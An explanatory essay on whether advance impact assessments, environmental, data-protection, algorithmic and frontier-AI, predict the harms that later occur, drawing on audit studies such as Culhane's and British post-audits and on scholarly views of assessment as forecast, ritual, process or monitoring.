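# Do impact assessments made in advance predict the harms that later occur?

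## What impact assessments are and how their forecasts can be checked

An impact assessment is a study of the effects that a project or system is likely to have on people or the environment, written before the project or system starts. Governments require these studies for dams, motorways and mines, for large collections of personal data and, more recently, for algorithms. The largest AI developers write their own before they release a new model. Assessments written in advance are called ex ante, and studies done after the results are known are called ex post. An ex ante assessment contains forecasts, which anyone with the right data can check years later.

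### Four kinds of assessment

The oldest kind of impact assessment is the environmental impact statement (EIS), which forecasts a project's environmental effects. The process that produces it is called environmental impact assessment (EIA). Both go back to the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), which the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), in *National Environmental Policy Act*, describes as the first federal statute to use the "impact statement" approach. NEPA covers major federal actions with significant environmental effects, including federal permits for private projects. As of July 2025, the act (U.S. Congress, *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969*, 2025) requires a statement to cover five things: the reasonably foreseeable effects, the project's unavoidable harms, the alternatives, including doing nothing, the balance between short-term use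 and long-term productivity, and any irreversible commitment of federal resources. A federal agency is responsible for the statement. The company behind the project may draft it, but the agency must supervise the drafting and evaluate the draft independently. The main text can be up to 150 pages, or 300 for an extraordinarily complex project, and other agencies and the public can read it.

An agency uses an EIS to decide whether to approve a project, change it or turn it down, but a forecast of serious harm does not oblige the agency to refuse. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a 2025 case about a planned railway in Utah, the Supreme Court described NEPA as a "procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", as the law firm Perkins Coie reports in *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision*. The Court also held 8–0 that the agency did not have to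 consider the effects of separate projects upstream and downstream of the railway, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*.

American practice is changing. The Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the government-wide rules for carrying out NEPA in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). In December 2026 President Trump signed a permitting law that CBS News called the biggest overhaul of the process in decades, in *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* (2026). While the bill was still before the Senate, Jones wrote in *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle* (2026) that it would tighten the timelines for NEPA reviews, and that critics therefore expected less scrutiny of environmental harm. Environmental impact assessment (EIA) began in the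 United States, but over 190 countries now have some form of EIA legislation, according to *The state of the art of environmental impact assessment (EIA)* (Retief, Bond and colleagues, 2026).

EU and UK law requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it processes personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk, for example by monitoring a public area on a large scale. *Data Protection Impact Assessments*, a guide from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists the minimum contents: a description of the processing and its purposes, a judgement on whether it is necessary and proportionate, an assessment of the risks to people's rights, and the measures planned against those risks. The organisation that decides how to use the data is accountable for the assessment, and its own project team normally does the work. The assessment is meant to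 help the organisation decide whether to go ahead and with which safeguards, and outsiders rarely take part in that decision. The organisation must consult the regulator only if high risks remain after the planned safeguards, and the law does not require it to publish the assessment.

An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a review of the likely effects of an automated or AI system on people, done before anyone uses the system. It has no single legal form. In the Canadian federal government's version, a department that wants to automate a decision fills in a questionnaire, and the answers produce a score that places the system in one of four impact levels. The department publishes the result. The level determines how much outside review and human involvement the department must arrange, but it does not by itself forbid the system.

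Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Before releasing one, its developer tests whether the model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and judges how much the planned safeguards would reduce the danger. The developer's staff write this assessment, sometimes with results from outside testers, and its leaders use it to decide whether to release the model and on what terms. Much as with a DPIA, the same company writes the assessment and acts on it. Most other people know the assessment only through the system card, a report the developer publishes with the model on its tests, risks and safeguards.

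### What a forecast can get right

Checking an assessment involves three questions. Did the assessor identify the right kind of harm? Did the assessor estimate its size or frequency correctly? Did the planned safeguards work? An assessment can pass on one question and fail on another.

Suppose a quarry is planned beside a village. An assessor forecasts that dust in the village air will reach 80 micrograms per cubic metre, or 40 if the quarry sprays its roads with water. The first figure is the risk before mitigation, which is the harm expected without any measures to prevent or reduce it. The second is the risk after mitigation, which is the harm expected if those measures work as planned. After the quarry opens, the measured level is 70. The assessor predicted the right kind of harm, but the level is well above the 40 forecast with spraying, and the measurement alone doesn't show why. The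 rock may have been dustier than the samples, or spraying may work less well than the assessor thought. The contractor may also have left the sprays off, in which case the forecast may have been quite good.

*Guidance for Implementing the Impact Assessment Follow-up International Best Practice Principles* (Morrison-Saunders and Arts, 2024) lists the accuracy of predictions and the effectiveness of mitigation as separate things to learn about. The new Hong Kong airport of the 1990s shows why. According to the *EIA Training Resource Manual* (2002), a handbook for people who teach environmental impact assessment, the predictions were reasonably accurate for the most part, but some of the recommended safeguards were never included in the building contracts.

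### How an audit works, step by step

An audit here means comparing the forecasts in an assessment with what happened. The auditor first lists every prediction in the document, which takes judgment. A sentence promising "no significant noise during construction or operation" could count as one prediction or two. Dipper (1998), in *Monitoring and Post-auditing in Environmental Impact Assessment*, reported 366 predictions from eight British projects, about 46 for each. A larger British study, *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, covered 865 predictions from 28 projects, about 31 for each. Differences between the projects may explain the gap, but counting rules can produce one like it too, and every percentage in an audit depends on the count.

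Then the auditor sets aside predictions that can't be tested. An auditable prediction is specific enough that later evidence can show it right or wrong. "Noise at the nearest house will stay below 55 decibels at night" is auditable, but "Effects on the landscape will be acceptable" is too vague. Numbers help, but a forecast can be auditable without them. In Dipper's sample, 78% of the predictions were qualitative and 57% were auditable, so at least 35% were both. Both British studies could test little more than half of their predictions, and their accuracy rates exclude the rest, including any forecasts too vague to test.

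Auditors then need to find out what happened, ideally from measurements taken before and after the project began, both at the site and at a similar place the project doesn't affect. Suppose the sediment in a river rises from 10 units to 16 below a new mine, and from 10 to 13 in the unaffected water upstream over the same months. The mine then accounts for about 3 of the 6 extra units, and heavy rain or something else for the rest. An auditor with only the downstream readings would attribute all 6 to the mine. Without measurements, auditors rely on weaker evidence, such as the site visits, interviews and documents used in the 28-project study.

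An auditor comparing a forecast with the outcome has to decide how close counts as accurate, preferably before seeing the results. The direction of the error also matters, and a verdict of "inaccurate" doesn't show whether the forecast overstated the harm or understated it, as a forecast of 40 would if the outcome were 70. Builders also change their plans, as they did with the Hong Kong airport, which differed from its design when built. The *EIA Training Resource Manual* lists late design changes among the common obstacles to auditing, because they alter the basis of the forecast.

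The steps so far start from the document, so on their own they miss any harm it doesn't mention. The last step, which the manual calls an "impact-backwards" approach, starts from the effects that occurred. The auditor confirms them by consulting people and checking the site, then looks at whether the assessment mentioned each one. Some cases require judgement. For example, American law did not require the agency to forecast pollution from oil wells that depend on the Utah railway. If those wells pollute a valley, an audit of the agency's legal compliance would leave that harm out, but an audit of whether the statement gave readers fair warning should count it.

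### Four outcomes, and why accuracy misleads

When an assessment rates a whole project "high risk" or "low risk", each project falls into one of four groups, depending on its rating and whether it later caused serious harm. In an invented set of 200 projects, 10 did so.

| Forecast | Serious harm occurred | No serious harm occurred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 6 hits | 14 false alarms | 20 |
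| Low risk | 4 missed harms | 176 correct all-clears | 180 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

A hit is a harm that the assessor forecast and that occurred. A missed harm is one that occurred although the assessor forecast no harm or only a low risk. A false alarm is a forecast harm that did not occur. A correct all-clear is a "low risk" rating for a project that caused no harm.

Overall accuracy is the share of verdicts that proved right. Here it is 91%, because 6 hits and 176 correct all-clears make 182 correct verdicts out of 200. An assessor who rated all 200 projects "low risk" without opening the files would be wrong about only the 10 harmful projects and would score 95%.

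The lazy assessor scores higher because harm is rare, but those verdicts give no reason to look harder at one project than at another. The difference shows in the rate of harm under each verdict. Of the 20 projects that the first assessor marked high risk, 30% caused serious harm, compared with about 2% of the 180 marked low risk. A regulator with ten inspectors would know where to send them. The projects that the lazy assessor marked low risk had a harm rate of 5%, the same as all projects together, so that label gives a regulator no information.

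Statisticians call the ability to tell cases apart "discrimination". One simple measure of it is the share of harmful projects that the assessor flagged minus the share of harmless projects that the assessor flagged. For the first assessor, that is 6 out of 10 (60%) minus 14 out of 190 (about 7%), or 53 percentage points. The lazy assessor gets 0 minus 0. Neither this measure nor overall accuracy accounts for how bad each mistake is, and one missed dam failure can easily outweigh 14 false alarms.

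Checking how well assessments predict harm requires counts of four outcomes: harms that were predicted and occurred, harms that were predicted but did not occur, harms that occurred without being predicted, and cases where no harm was predicted and none occurred. An audit that reports only the share of predictions that came true gives something close to overall accuracy. If most of the predictions were that a minor effect would stay minor, an assessor who predicted minor effects every time would also get a high share.

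### Two standing difficulties

Hardly anyone collects the outcome data needed to check a forecast. Doing so is called follow-up, which means monitoring a project after approval and comparing the results with the forecast. Dipper found in 1998 that audits of predictions were not widespread. Ahammed (2007), in *The Role of Monitoring and Auditing in Environmental Impact Assessment (EIA) Process*, placed monitoring and auditing among the weakest parts of EIA worldwide, and Retief and colleagues still list poor follow-up as a weakness in 2026. Developers have little incentive to monitor, because it costs money and they already have their approval. NEPA requires five things in an impact statement, and a plan for checking it later is not one of them. Morrison-Saunders and Arts note that where follow-up does take place, the developer normally manages, performs or pays for most of it. The developer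 also has the least to gain from discovering a missed harm. Some harms take longer to appear than any audit lasts. A large oil spill may happen once in decades, and heavy metals do their damage in small repeated doses.

Missing data make audits rarer and also bias their results in the assessor's favour. The *EIA Training Resource Manual* advises monitoring teams to concentrate on the significant impacts that the assessment predicted. This is sensible with a limited budget, but it means that effects nobody forecast also go unmeasured. If a project causes a harm that nobody observes, an audit counts the project as a correct all-clear. If monitoring also missed two of the four harms that the first assessor missed in the table, that assessor would seem to have caught 6 harmful projects out of 8 instead of 6 out of 10.

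The other difficulty is that a forecast can lead people to prevent the harm it names. Suppose the managers of the six projects in the "hits" box read the assessment and prevented the harm in five of them. The table would now show 1 hit and 19 false alarms, and the assessor would seem to have caught only one harmful project in five because the managers acted on the warnings. Forecasts for projects that an agency refuses are even harder to check, since there is no outcome to compare them with. An AI developer faces the same problem when it forecasts misuse of a model, builds filters against it and then sees little misuse, since the filters may have worked or the danger may never have been there.

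Auditors can partly check a forecast even when safeguards have changed the outcome. If the assessor gave the risk both before and after mitigation, the auditor can check whether the safeguards were running and compare the outcome with the post-mitigation figure. The auditor can test the pre-mitigation figure only with cases where the safeguard was absent, such as a similar quarry that never sprayed its roads, or weeks when the spray pump was broken.

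## Four views of what impact assessments achieve

People who study impact assessment disagree about what it is for, and so about what evidence would show that it works. Some treat an assessment as a forecast that should be accurate. Others see it as a ritual that helps projects get approved. Some value the early questions and the written record whether or not the forecasts are accurate, and others want most of the effort to go into monitoring after approval. One person can hold several of these views. The law professor Selbst, in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), explains how firms can strip an assessment of substance, but still thinks governments may gain from requiring one.

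### Assessment as forecasting

Selbst recounts that before NEPA, American officials handled environmental questions case by case and did not routinely consider a project's effects. With NEPA, Congress required agencies to take a "systematic, interdisciplinary approach" and to describe the effects of what they planned. The reasoning is that experts can foresee most of those effects, and that officials who know them will choose better. For example, an agency choosing between two routes for a road needs forecasts accurate enough to show which is better.

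Assessors forecast an effect by estimating two futures, one with the project and one without it, and taking the difference. For a river, they compare the likely level of pollutants with the level they would expect without the project. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, find the same method in fiscal impact assessment, which compares a town's finances with and without a new development. Environmental assessments draw on many kinds of expert, including wildlife biologists, archaeologists and specialists in how rivers shape the land, and these experts can build on each other's forecasts. A chemist can estimate how a toxin will spread through groundwater, a doctor what it will do to the body, and a psychologist how exposure will affect children's learning.

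This kind of forecasting should work best for familiar projects. Dust and noise follow the same physics at every quarry, and an assessor can check new figures against those from earlier quarries. Assessors also have a reason to improve, because the public can see when a written forecast was wrong. People who see assessment as forecasting would judge it by its accuracy, counting missed harms and false alarms separately.

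However, nobody observes the future without the project, so Metcalf and colleagues call the assessment of impacts "as much a thought experiment as an empirical endeavor". Readings upstream of a mine can be used to estimate conditions without the mine, but it is much harder to find two job markets that differ only in whether employers use a hiring algorithm. Assessors also have few past cases to draw on when a technology is new. Selbst argues that impact assessments are most useful for projects with "unknown and hard-to-measure impacts on society", but experts are least able to forecast the effects of those projects.

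### Assessment as ritual

Sceptics regard the assessment as paperwork. The party that wants approval often pays the assessor and supplies much of the information, which an understaffed regulator can't check in detail. Selbst reports the same complaint from practitioners of social impact assessment, which studies a project's effects on communities. They observed that developers tend to produce assessments that only just satisfy the regulator.

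Selbst explains how this happens with the idea of "legal managerialism", in which managers reshape a legal duty to fit their organisation's goals. In a company, those are mostly profit and efficiency. He draws on Lauren Edelman, who found that firms responding to anti-discrimination law talk more about diversity than about discrimination, because it is easier to make a business case for diversity. Ari Waldman similarly found that companies subject to privacy law take data security more seriously than consumers' privacy, because the effect of security on profits is clearer.

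Edelman describes how firms can gradually make a law ineffective without anyone acting in bad faith. The law is ambiguous, so each firm decides for itself what it requires. The firm's staff come to see the duty as a legal risk and respond with something visible, such as a compliance office or a training course. Managers then run the office so that it doesn't interfere with business. Eventually judges accept the office as evidence of compliance, even if the discrimination that the law prohibits continues.

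Selbst expects AIAs to go the same way. Lawmakers have to leave the duty open because only the developer knows its system well enough to say what matters, but this also lets the developer interpret the duty to suit itself. He already sees this pattern in technology companies' voluntary "AI ethics" programmes. Investors pressed the staff in charge to treat ethics as a way to avoid losses, the companies adopted checklists and appointed ethics officers, and moral questions became technical problems that better design could solve.

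More enforcement would not necessarily help. Selbst points out that a fine for skipping an assessment does not improve the quality of assessments and encourages firms to treat them as forms to fill in. Outside assessors may not help much either, since they depend on the industry for work and so need a reputation for being easy to deal with. Metcalf and colleagues worry that a company judging its own assessments could reduce the exercise to ticking a box to confirm that it had assessed its system, without describing the system or its likely effects.

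American law offers little protection against poor assessments. By 1980 the Supreme Court was already treating the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) as purely procedural, and Selbst thinks this reading led American lawyers to see impact assessments in general the same way. If assessments do work that way, a firm that completes every step has complied, even if it predicted harms poorly.

This argument rests mostly on studies of employment and privacy law, and their findings are mixed. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan argued that companies take privacy more seriously once it is part of their ordinary risk analysis. Edelman found that compliance staff who believe in a law's purpose can make compliance structures work. So even on the sceptics' account, some firms should produce serious assessments. Julie Cohen goes further than Edelman and traces the problem to a habit of putting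 market goals first, which shapes the rules as well as the firms. Selbst would have lawmakers set some concrete minimum standards, which leave firms less room for interpretation, and use assessments for the rest, though one could conclude from Cohen's work that governments should give up on assessments that leave companies so much discretion.

### Assessment as process

Selbst still supports AIAs because he values them for two purposes other than forecasting. One is to make the people who build a system think about its effects before they build it, when changes are still easy to make. The other is to produce a record of what they decided and why. Neither purpose requires accurate forecasts, and the record may be most useful when the forecasts have failed.

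Selbst illustrates this with a hiring algorithm that turns out to discriminate. If the assessment was a form with fixed answers, like much of the Canadian government's questionnaire, an investigator may learn from it that the system used personal data from a single source, but not whether either fact had anything to do with the discrimination. If the form had asked the designers which data they used, why they chose them and what effects they expected, the investigator could trace the decision that went wrong. Open questions also leave room for problems that the regulator never thought of. Selbst cites a satirical paper by Os Keyes, Jevan Hutson and Meredith Durbin, in which an imaginary algorithm for choosing which elderly people to turn into food passes the usual tests of fairness, accountability and transparency.

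Selbst accepts that managerialism will weaken the early thinking, and he expects that thinking to improve systems only in organisations with a sense of social obligation. He argues that documentation "is what really can make an AIA regime worthwhile", because it doesn't need every firm to cooperate. Companies run into similar problems, so once enough of them have written down what they tried, further reports add little. Other firms can learn even from a failed attempt to fix a biased system, provided the firm that made it describes what it did. Selbst also hopes that firms will copy industry leaders who take the duty seriously. Even so, he presents the AIA as "an achievable second-best approach" that could prepare the way for firmer regulation.

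This depends on firms writing things down honestly, and the pressures that distort their early thinking could distort the record too. Selbst expects companies to write more vaguely if they have to publish, because competitors and critics will read the result. He is therefore open to letting companies deal with the regulator in private, as they can with DPIAs. The regulator could then publish the general lessons. But he also says that secrecy makes it easier for the industry to capture the regulator.

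Metcalf and colleagues put more weight on accountability, which they say exists only when someone has to explain a project to a body that can question the explanation and demand changes. In environmental assessment, the developer answers to a separate agency, but a company that commissions a human rights impact assessment usually decides for itself which findings to act on. By this standard, the human rights assessment creates little accountability, even if everything in it is true.

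They also question what an "impact" is. In their account, an impact is something measurable that institutions have agreed to count as a stand-in for the harm people suffer. An environmental assessor measures pollutants in a river, but not the harms themselves, such as illness, inedible crops and lost enjoyment of the river. Regulators once permitted levels of lead exposure that researchers later linked to cognitive and behavioural damage in children, so a forecast that a factory would stay within the permitted level could have been accurate while children came to harm.

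Their main example is Facebook in Myanmar. Critics accused the company of playing a key role in a conflict that forced about 650,000 Rohingya refugees to flee to Bangladesh. In 2018 a consultancy assessed Facebook's effect on human rights there, using the UN's list of rights. The impacts it recorded included one on the right to security, because Facebook might fail to remove accounts that incited violence. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the report did not mention the refugee crisis. The case shows how much the official categories can differ from what happened to people, but it doesn't test foresight, because the consultants were writing after the event.

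Even a careful assessor can't be sure of having found all the harms. Checking whether an assessment covers them would take a list of the harms, and getting that list takes an assessment. Metcalf and colleagues call this circle the "assessor's regress". They think it can end only when experts from different fields and the people likely to be harmed reach agreement before a body with real authority. Once a system is in use, another way out is to look for the harms that occurred, although Metcalf and colleagues note that outside auditors usually can't see how the system works. On their argument, accurate forecasts would still help, though they are of little use if they predict the wrong quantity.

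### Monitoring after approval

Others accept that accuracy matters but doubt that anyone can achieve it in advance. Karkkainen, in *Toward a smarter NEPA* (2002), calls predictions made before a project "inevitably inexact and contestable". He blames this for two opposite complaints about NEPA, that it is weak and that it is slow and expensive. Because every forecast is open to dispute, he argues, opponents can challenge a statement's adequacy in court, and agencies protect themselves by writing longer statements that are expensive and uninformative. *NEPA, monitoring, and adaptive management*, a US technical report, makes the argument on scientific grounds: "Scientific uncertainties prevent environmental impacts from being reliably or precisely predicted." It still describes assessment before approval as essential, though not sufficient.

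Morrison-Saunders and Arts have worked for more than two decades on what should happen after an assessment, largely through the International Association for Impact Assessment, the field's professional body. In *EIA follow-up* (2007), the first version of their principles, Morrison-Saunders, Marshall and Arts argued that follow-up was needed "to prevent EIA being just a pro forma exercise". They share that worry with the sceptics but think better practice can deal with it.

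The current version, by Arts and Morrison-Saunders (2022) in *Impact Assessment Follow-up*, describes good follow-up. Planning starts early in the assessment, and the arrangements are in place by the time the project is approved. The developer and regulator agree in advance how they will measure performance and what will happen if the developer breaks its commitments. Monitoring continues through construction and operation and, where relevant, until the site closes. The results are used for "adaptive management", which means changing the safeguards as evidence comes in. For example, a road authority might put up noise barriers beside a new motorway, measure the noise at the houses behind them, and add to the barriers if the noise exceeds the agreed limit. Even if the original forecast was quite wrong, the residents might not suffer for long.

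Under this approach, the forecast is mainly used to decide what to watch and to establish the starting conditions. For Arts and Morrison-Saunders, the primary purpose of follow-up is to learn about a project's outcomes so that people can manage the project. Learning how well the assessment performed is secondary and outside the scope of their principles. An earlier version of the principles listed "Does EIA work?" among the questions that follow-up could address, as shown in *Formalizing revised EIA follow-up best practice principles*, where Morrison-Saunders, Arts and Mottee invited colleagues to revise that version. The priority makes sense for the residents beside the motorway, but even good follow-up may therefore produce little evidence about forecasts.

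Monitoring has its own weak points. Arts and Morrison-Saunders want follow-up to reveal unexpected consequences, but teams that measure only the predicted effects will miss them, and a wider search costs more money. Monitoring can prompt a road authority to raise a noise barrier, but it can't bring back a species that lived only in a flooded valley. For irreversible harms like that, only a warning before approval helps, so the people deciding have to rely on a forecast.

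### Where the views part

The arguments lead to different answers on five questions that evidence could settle, at least in part.

| Question | Forecasting | Ritual | Process | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do forecasts match outcomes? | Yes, for most effects of familiar projects | Only when they are vague or promise little change | Unevenly, but this is the wrong test | Often not, especially for new kinds of project |
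| Do errors lean towards understating harm? | No, they go both ways | Yes, in favour of whoever wants approval | Yes, because assessors leave out harms that nobody agreed to count | Not necessarily, since uncertainty alone can explain them |
| Does the environmental record carry over to data and algorithms? | Only where assessors can learn from similar past systems | Yes, and firms that judge themselves will do worse | The value of early questions and records does | Yes, since surprises are at least as likely |
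| Does assessment reduce harm it does not foresee? | Rarely | No | Yes, through early redesign and later learning | Only if someone keeps watching and can change the project |
| Does any of this apply to frontier models? | Yes, if tests before release predict real use | Yes, since the developer both writes the assessment and decides | Yes, if outsiders can see the record and demand changes | Yes, with most of the effort after release |

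A high accuracy rate would not refute the sceptics, because an assessor who always wrote "minor effect" would also have a high rate. The sceptics would want evidence that the projects rated "high risk" are the ones that later cause harm. The share of forecasts too vague to test also matters, because an assessor who expects harm has a reason to write vaguely.

The direction of the errors is the best way to tell honest uncertainty from self-interest. Assessors who are merely unsure should overstate harm about as often as they understate it, while those with a stake in approval should mostly understate it. But assessors may also understate harm because they are sincerely optimistic or, as Metcalf and colleagues would expect, because of what they agreed to measure.

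Environmental assessments offer the longest record for judging assessments of data and algorithms, but software differs from a quarry in ways that affect all four views. Quarry dust follows known physics, and neighbours can see it. Selbst notes that companies develop almost all AI systems privately and secretly, and Metcalf and colleagues describe the harms of algorithms as dispersed, so both the forecasts and the outcomes should be harder to check. But software is far cheaper to change than a dam, which helps the case for monitoring.

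The process view depends most on whether assessments reduce harms they don't foresee. Because counting correct forecasts can't answer this, testing it requires comparing similar projects with and without an assessment, or finding evidence that designers changed something because they had to write an assessment.

Frontier models make several of these disagreements sharper. Each new model can do things that earlier ones could not, so past cases may be a poor guide. Millions of people may use a model within days, so they can discover problems quickly. Whether that is soon enough depends on the harm. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that people have already downloaded.

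## Environmental forecasts compared with what happened

American federal agencies wrote 10,475 environmental impact statements in the ten years after NEPA became law. In the early 1980s, a team led by Paul Culhane checked whether the forecasts in 29 of them had come true. His account, "Decision Making by Voluminous Speculation", appears in Environment Canada's conference proceedings, *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987).

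### An American audit of 239 impacts

Culhane's team randomly selected 150 environmental impact statements filed between 1974 and 1978, then chose 29 of them for fieldwork. These were split roughly equally among water projects, public land, highways, buildings and energy plants. The team preferred projects that agencies had carried out before 1979, which left about five years of results to examine.

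The team counted 1,105 forecasts in the 29 statements, treating any passage about a project's future consequences as a forecast. Fewer than a quarter included a number, 11% predicted no impact, and the remaining 65% used only words. Only one forecast gave the likelihood of an impact as a number. When the writers said how serious an impact would be, they called it insignificant about seven times as often as significant.

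The team then looked for evidence on 239 of the forecast impacts, using agency records, local statistics and 120 interviews with people who knew the projects. It found adequate figures for 53% of these impacts. For the rest it relied on documents, interviews and simple facts, such as whether an agency had carried out a promised safeguard. Culhane had planned to put all the data into one statistical model, but they were too uneven, so the team rated each case separately. He called this an "interocular trauma test", a phrase he took from Donald Campbell, meaning that a result counts if it hits you between the eyes.

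The US Army Corps of Engineers made one of the better forecasts, for Paint Creek Dam in Ohio. It expected the reservoir to separate into layers in warm months, with a warm top layer 10 to 20 feet deep and no oxygen at the bottom. It then measured temperature and oxygen at many depths about once a month. The top layer was usually nearer 10 feet than 20, and the bottom water lost its oxygen in summer. Culhane rated the forecast "close".

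The team rated 65 of the 239 impacts, or 27%, "close". It judged another four to be complicated but arguably accurate, and placed 64 "within range of a vague forecast".

Only 15 impacts plainly contradicted the forecast. For a new housing estate beside a firing range in Virginia, the forecast was that there was "no possibility that projectiles would overshoot the range". In April 1983, poor shooting by military police sent a few dozen stray bullets into houses and gardens on the estate. In Massachusetts, the Corps deepened a harbour as planned so that larger tankers could use it, but was wrong about who would use it. The number of deep-draught ships fell from between 30 and 50 a year to between 15 and 25, because the power station that had been their main customer closed at about the same time.

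In the interviews, the team found only three impacts that the statements had not mentioned, and two of those were small and beneficial. The harmful one came from dredging in Tacoma harbour, which may have stirred up toxic sediment. The team found five more impacts that the writers had understated so badly that it didn't regard them as properly anticipated. The Environmental Protection Agency had predicted one of these in its comments, and the Corps had flatly denied it.

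Culhane grouped his ratings into four ranks, and the accuracy rate depends on how many of them count as accurate. The top rank, which contains the "close" and arguably accurate forecasts, gives 29%. Adding the second rank, which consists mostly of vague forecasts, gives 64%, and adding the third gives 92%. The bottom rank contains the 15 contradictions and the five harmful impacts that the writers missed or badly understated. Culhane summed up the forecasts as "not inaccurate" and said he chose the double negative on purpose.

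### Two British audits

In the same Environment Canada volume, Brian Clark, Ron Bisset and Paul Tomlinson describe an audit of four British projects: two oil terminals, a steelworks and a reservoir. They chose projects with plenty of monitoring data and considered only effects on the natural, physical environment. They found 791 predictions and could check 94 of them.

The auditors dropped only 19 predictions for bad wording, partly because they interpreted loose predictions wherever they could. Another 407 depended on conditions that never arose. Most of these came from the Flotta oil terminal in Orkney, whose assessors had forecast how oil would spread from many possible spills in many kinds of weather. A further 184 applied to designs that the developers later changed, mainly at the Redcar steelworks, and 87 lacked data on the outcome. The auditors reached a firm verdict on 77 of the remaining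 94 and judged 44 of those accurate. That is 57% of the predictions with a firm verdict and less than 6% of all the predictions in the documents.

The second figure is unfair to the assessors, who are not to blame when a forecast about an oil spill cannot be tested because no oil spilled. Even so, a reader could later check the accuracy of only about one in ten of the forecasts in those documents.

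Christopher Wood, Ben Dipper and Carys Jones published the larger British study, *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, in 2000. They could check 488 (56%) of the assessors' 865 predictions, and judged 383 of these "accurate" or "nearly accurate" and 105 inaccurate. The accurate and nearly accurate predictions therefore made up 78.5% of those they could check and 44% of the total.

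The true accuracy of the 865 predictions lies between 44%, if all 377 unchecked predictions were wrong, and 88%, if all of them were right. The 79% accuracy of the checked predictions would be a fair estimate if the unchecked ones were similar. There is reason to doubt that, because the main obstacles to checking were missing data, vague or ambiguous wording, and timing. Assessors may write vaguely where they are least sure, and developers may not measure the effects that are hardest to forecast.

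Dipper reported preliminary results in 1998 in which nearly three-quarters of the auditable predictions from eight British projects were accurate. This is close to 79%, but it shouldn't count as independent support because the eight projects appear to belong to the same research as the 28.

Wood, Dipper and Jones found only six impacts that nobody had predicted, about one for every five projects, and Culhane found three. These findings suggest that environmental assessors seldom overlook an effect altogether. The counts depend, however, on how researchers looked for unpredicted impacts. Nearby residents can tell an interviewer about bullets in the garden, but they are much less likely to notice a slow fall in the number of fish.

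### What vague wording does to an accuracy rate

Vague forecasts can be sensible. Culhane's example is Shepard Park, a group of apartment blocks in St Paul, Minnesota. Its assessors noted that school enrollment was falling and wrote that the school system "has sufficient capacity to handle additional students" from the development. The local school had shrunk from almost 600 pupils to about 300, so the forecast would have been correct for any change from a further fall to a doubling. Culhane rated it "within range of a vague forecast", but he also thought it was a perfectly good answer to people's question of whether there was room.

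Assessors also benefit from making vague forecasts. If they give a figure for noise or pupil numbers, an objector can hire an expert to dispute it, a regulator can turn it into a legal limit, and later measurements may show it was wrong. Saying that the effect "will be acceptable" avoids these risks and still sounds confident. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, an article by EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, suggests that assessors leave out their uncertainty partly to look confident and avoid challenge. It also describes many of their statements as vague and impossible to verify.

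Vague wording can raise a measured accuracy rate. Suppose an assessor makes 100 forecasts and would get 60 right if she stated them all precisely. She is fairly sure of 50, and 40 of those are right. She is unsure of the other 50, of which only 20 would be right, so she words them too vaguely for any outcome to contradict them. An auditor who counts vague forecasts as accurate will score her at 90%, and one who excludes them will score her at 80% (40 out of 50).

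Vague forecasts can raise or lower an audit's measured accuracy, depending on how they are counted. Culhane put them in a separate category, so a reader can remove them. Without these 64 forecasts, the share in his top two ranks falls from 64% to 51%, and the strictest measure rises from 29% to 39%. Wood, Dipper and Jones excluded vague predictions from their 79% accuracy figure, so these predictions don't inflate it. However, their published totals don't separate the vague predictions among the 377 unchecked ones from those that only lacked data.

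Peter Duinker, another contributor to the Environment Canada volume, argued for quantitative predictions in a paper titled "Better Quantitative and Wrong than Qualitative and Untestable!" Clark, Bisset and Tomlinson agreed that assessors should write each prediction as a hypothesis, with a time, a place and a probability. The Shepard Park forecast might then have been that the apartments would very probably add fewer than 50 pupils to the local school within five years. Culhane disagreed, arguing that Congress had wanted agencies to think about consequences and expose their plans to criticism, not to produce thousands of documents for the convenience of "number-crunching evaluators".

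A school board may need only a yes or no, but a vague forecast is of little use when the decision depends on the size of the impact. Culhane acknowledged that a forecast nobody can quantify is useless for calculating a project's net benefits.

### Forecasting only the direction

A forecast is also more likely to pass an audit that checks only whether things got better or worse. Green, Ashton and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Predicted and observed impacts of COVID-19 lockdowns*, which compared two health impact assessments, one Scottish and one Welsh, with data from up to December 2021. These assessments do for a policy's effects on health roughly what an EIS does for a project's effects on the environment. Green and colleagues had found no earlier study that checked the predictions in a health impact assessment against what happened.

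Five people wrote the Scottish assessment in one week in March 2020, just before lockdown began. Six people wrote the Welsh one during lockdown, between 1 April and 11 May, and interviewed 15 people with relevant knowledge. Both teams forecast lost income, loneliness, more domestic abuse, disrupted schooling and cleaner air from reduced traffic, and nearly all of this happened.

Many of these forecasts were close to certain. Closing workplaces is bound to cost some people their income, so predicting the direction of the effect is a modest achievement, even in a week. Green and colleagues did not test whether the assessors had judged the scale or severity of the effects correctly. They had also helped write the assessments, which they acknowledge might have biased their conclusions, although authors from the two countries could check each other's work to some extent.

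On crime, the Scottish team saw a "potential for unrest", while the Welsh team, which had early police reports, expected a fall. Crime fell overall, and neither country had significant unrest. Green and colleagues mark both forecasts as confirmed in their summary table, but in their discussion they call the Welsh team more correct. The Scottish forecast is hard to refute because it mentioned only a "potential", and unrest was possible even though it didn't occur.

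Both teams also expected older people's mental health to suffer most, but older people reported less anxiety and loneliness than younger people did. The Welsh team foresaw opportunities for local tourism, but neither team foresaw the traffic, higher accommodation prices and environmental damage that came with it. These second-order effects appeared only after people had adapted to the restrictions. The British auditors of the 1980s similarly found that most of the impacts missing from the statements they studied occurred away from the project, for example where contractors dug the stone and gravel for it.

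### Which effects assessors forecast best

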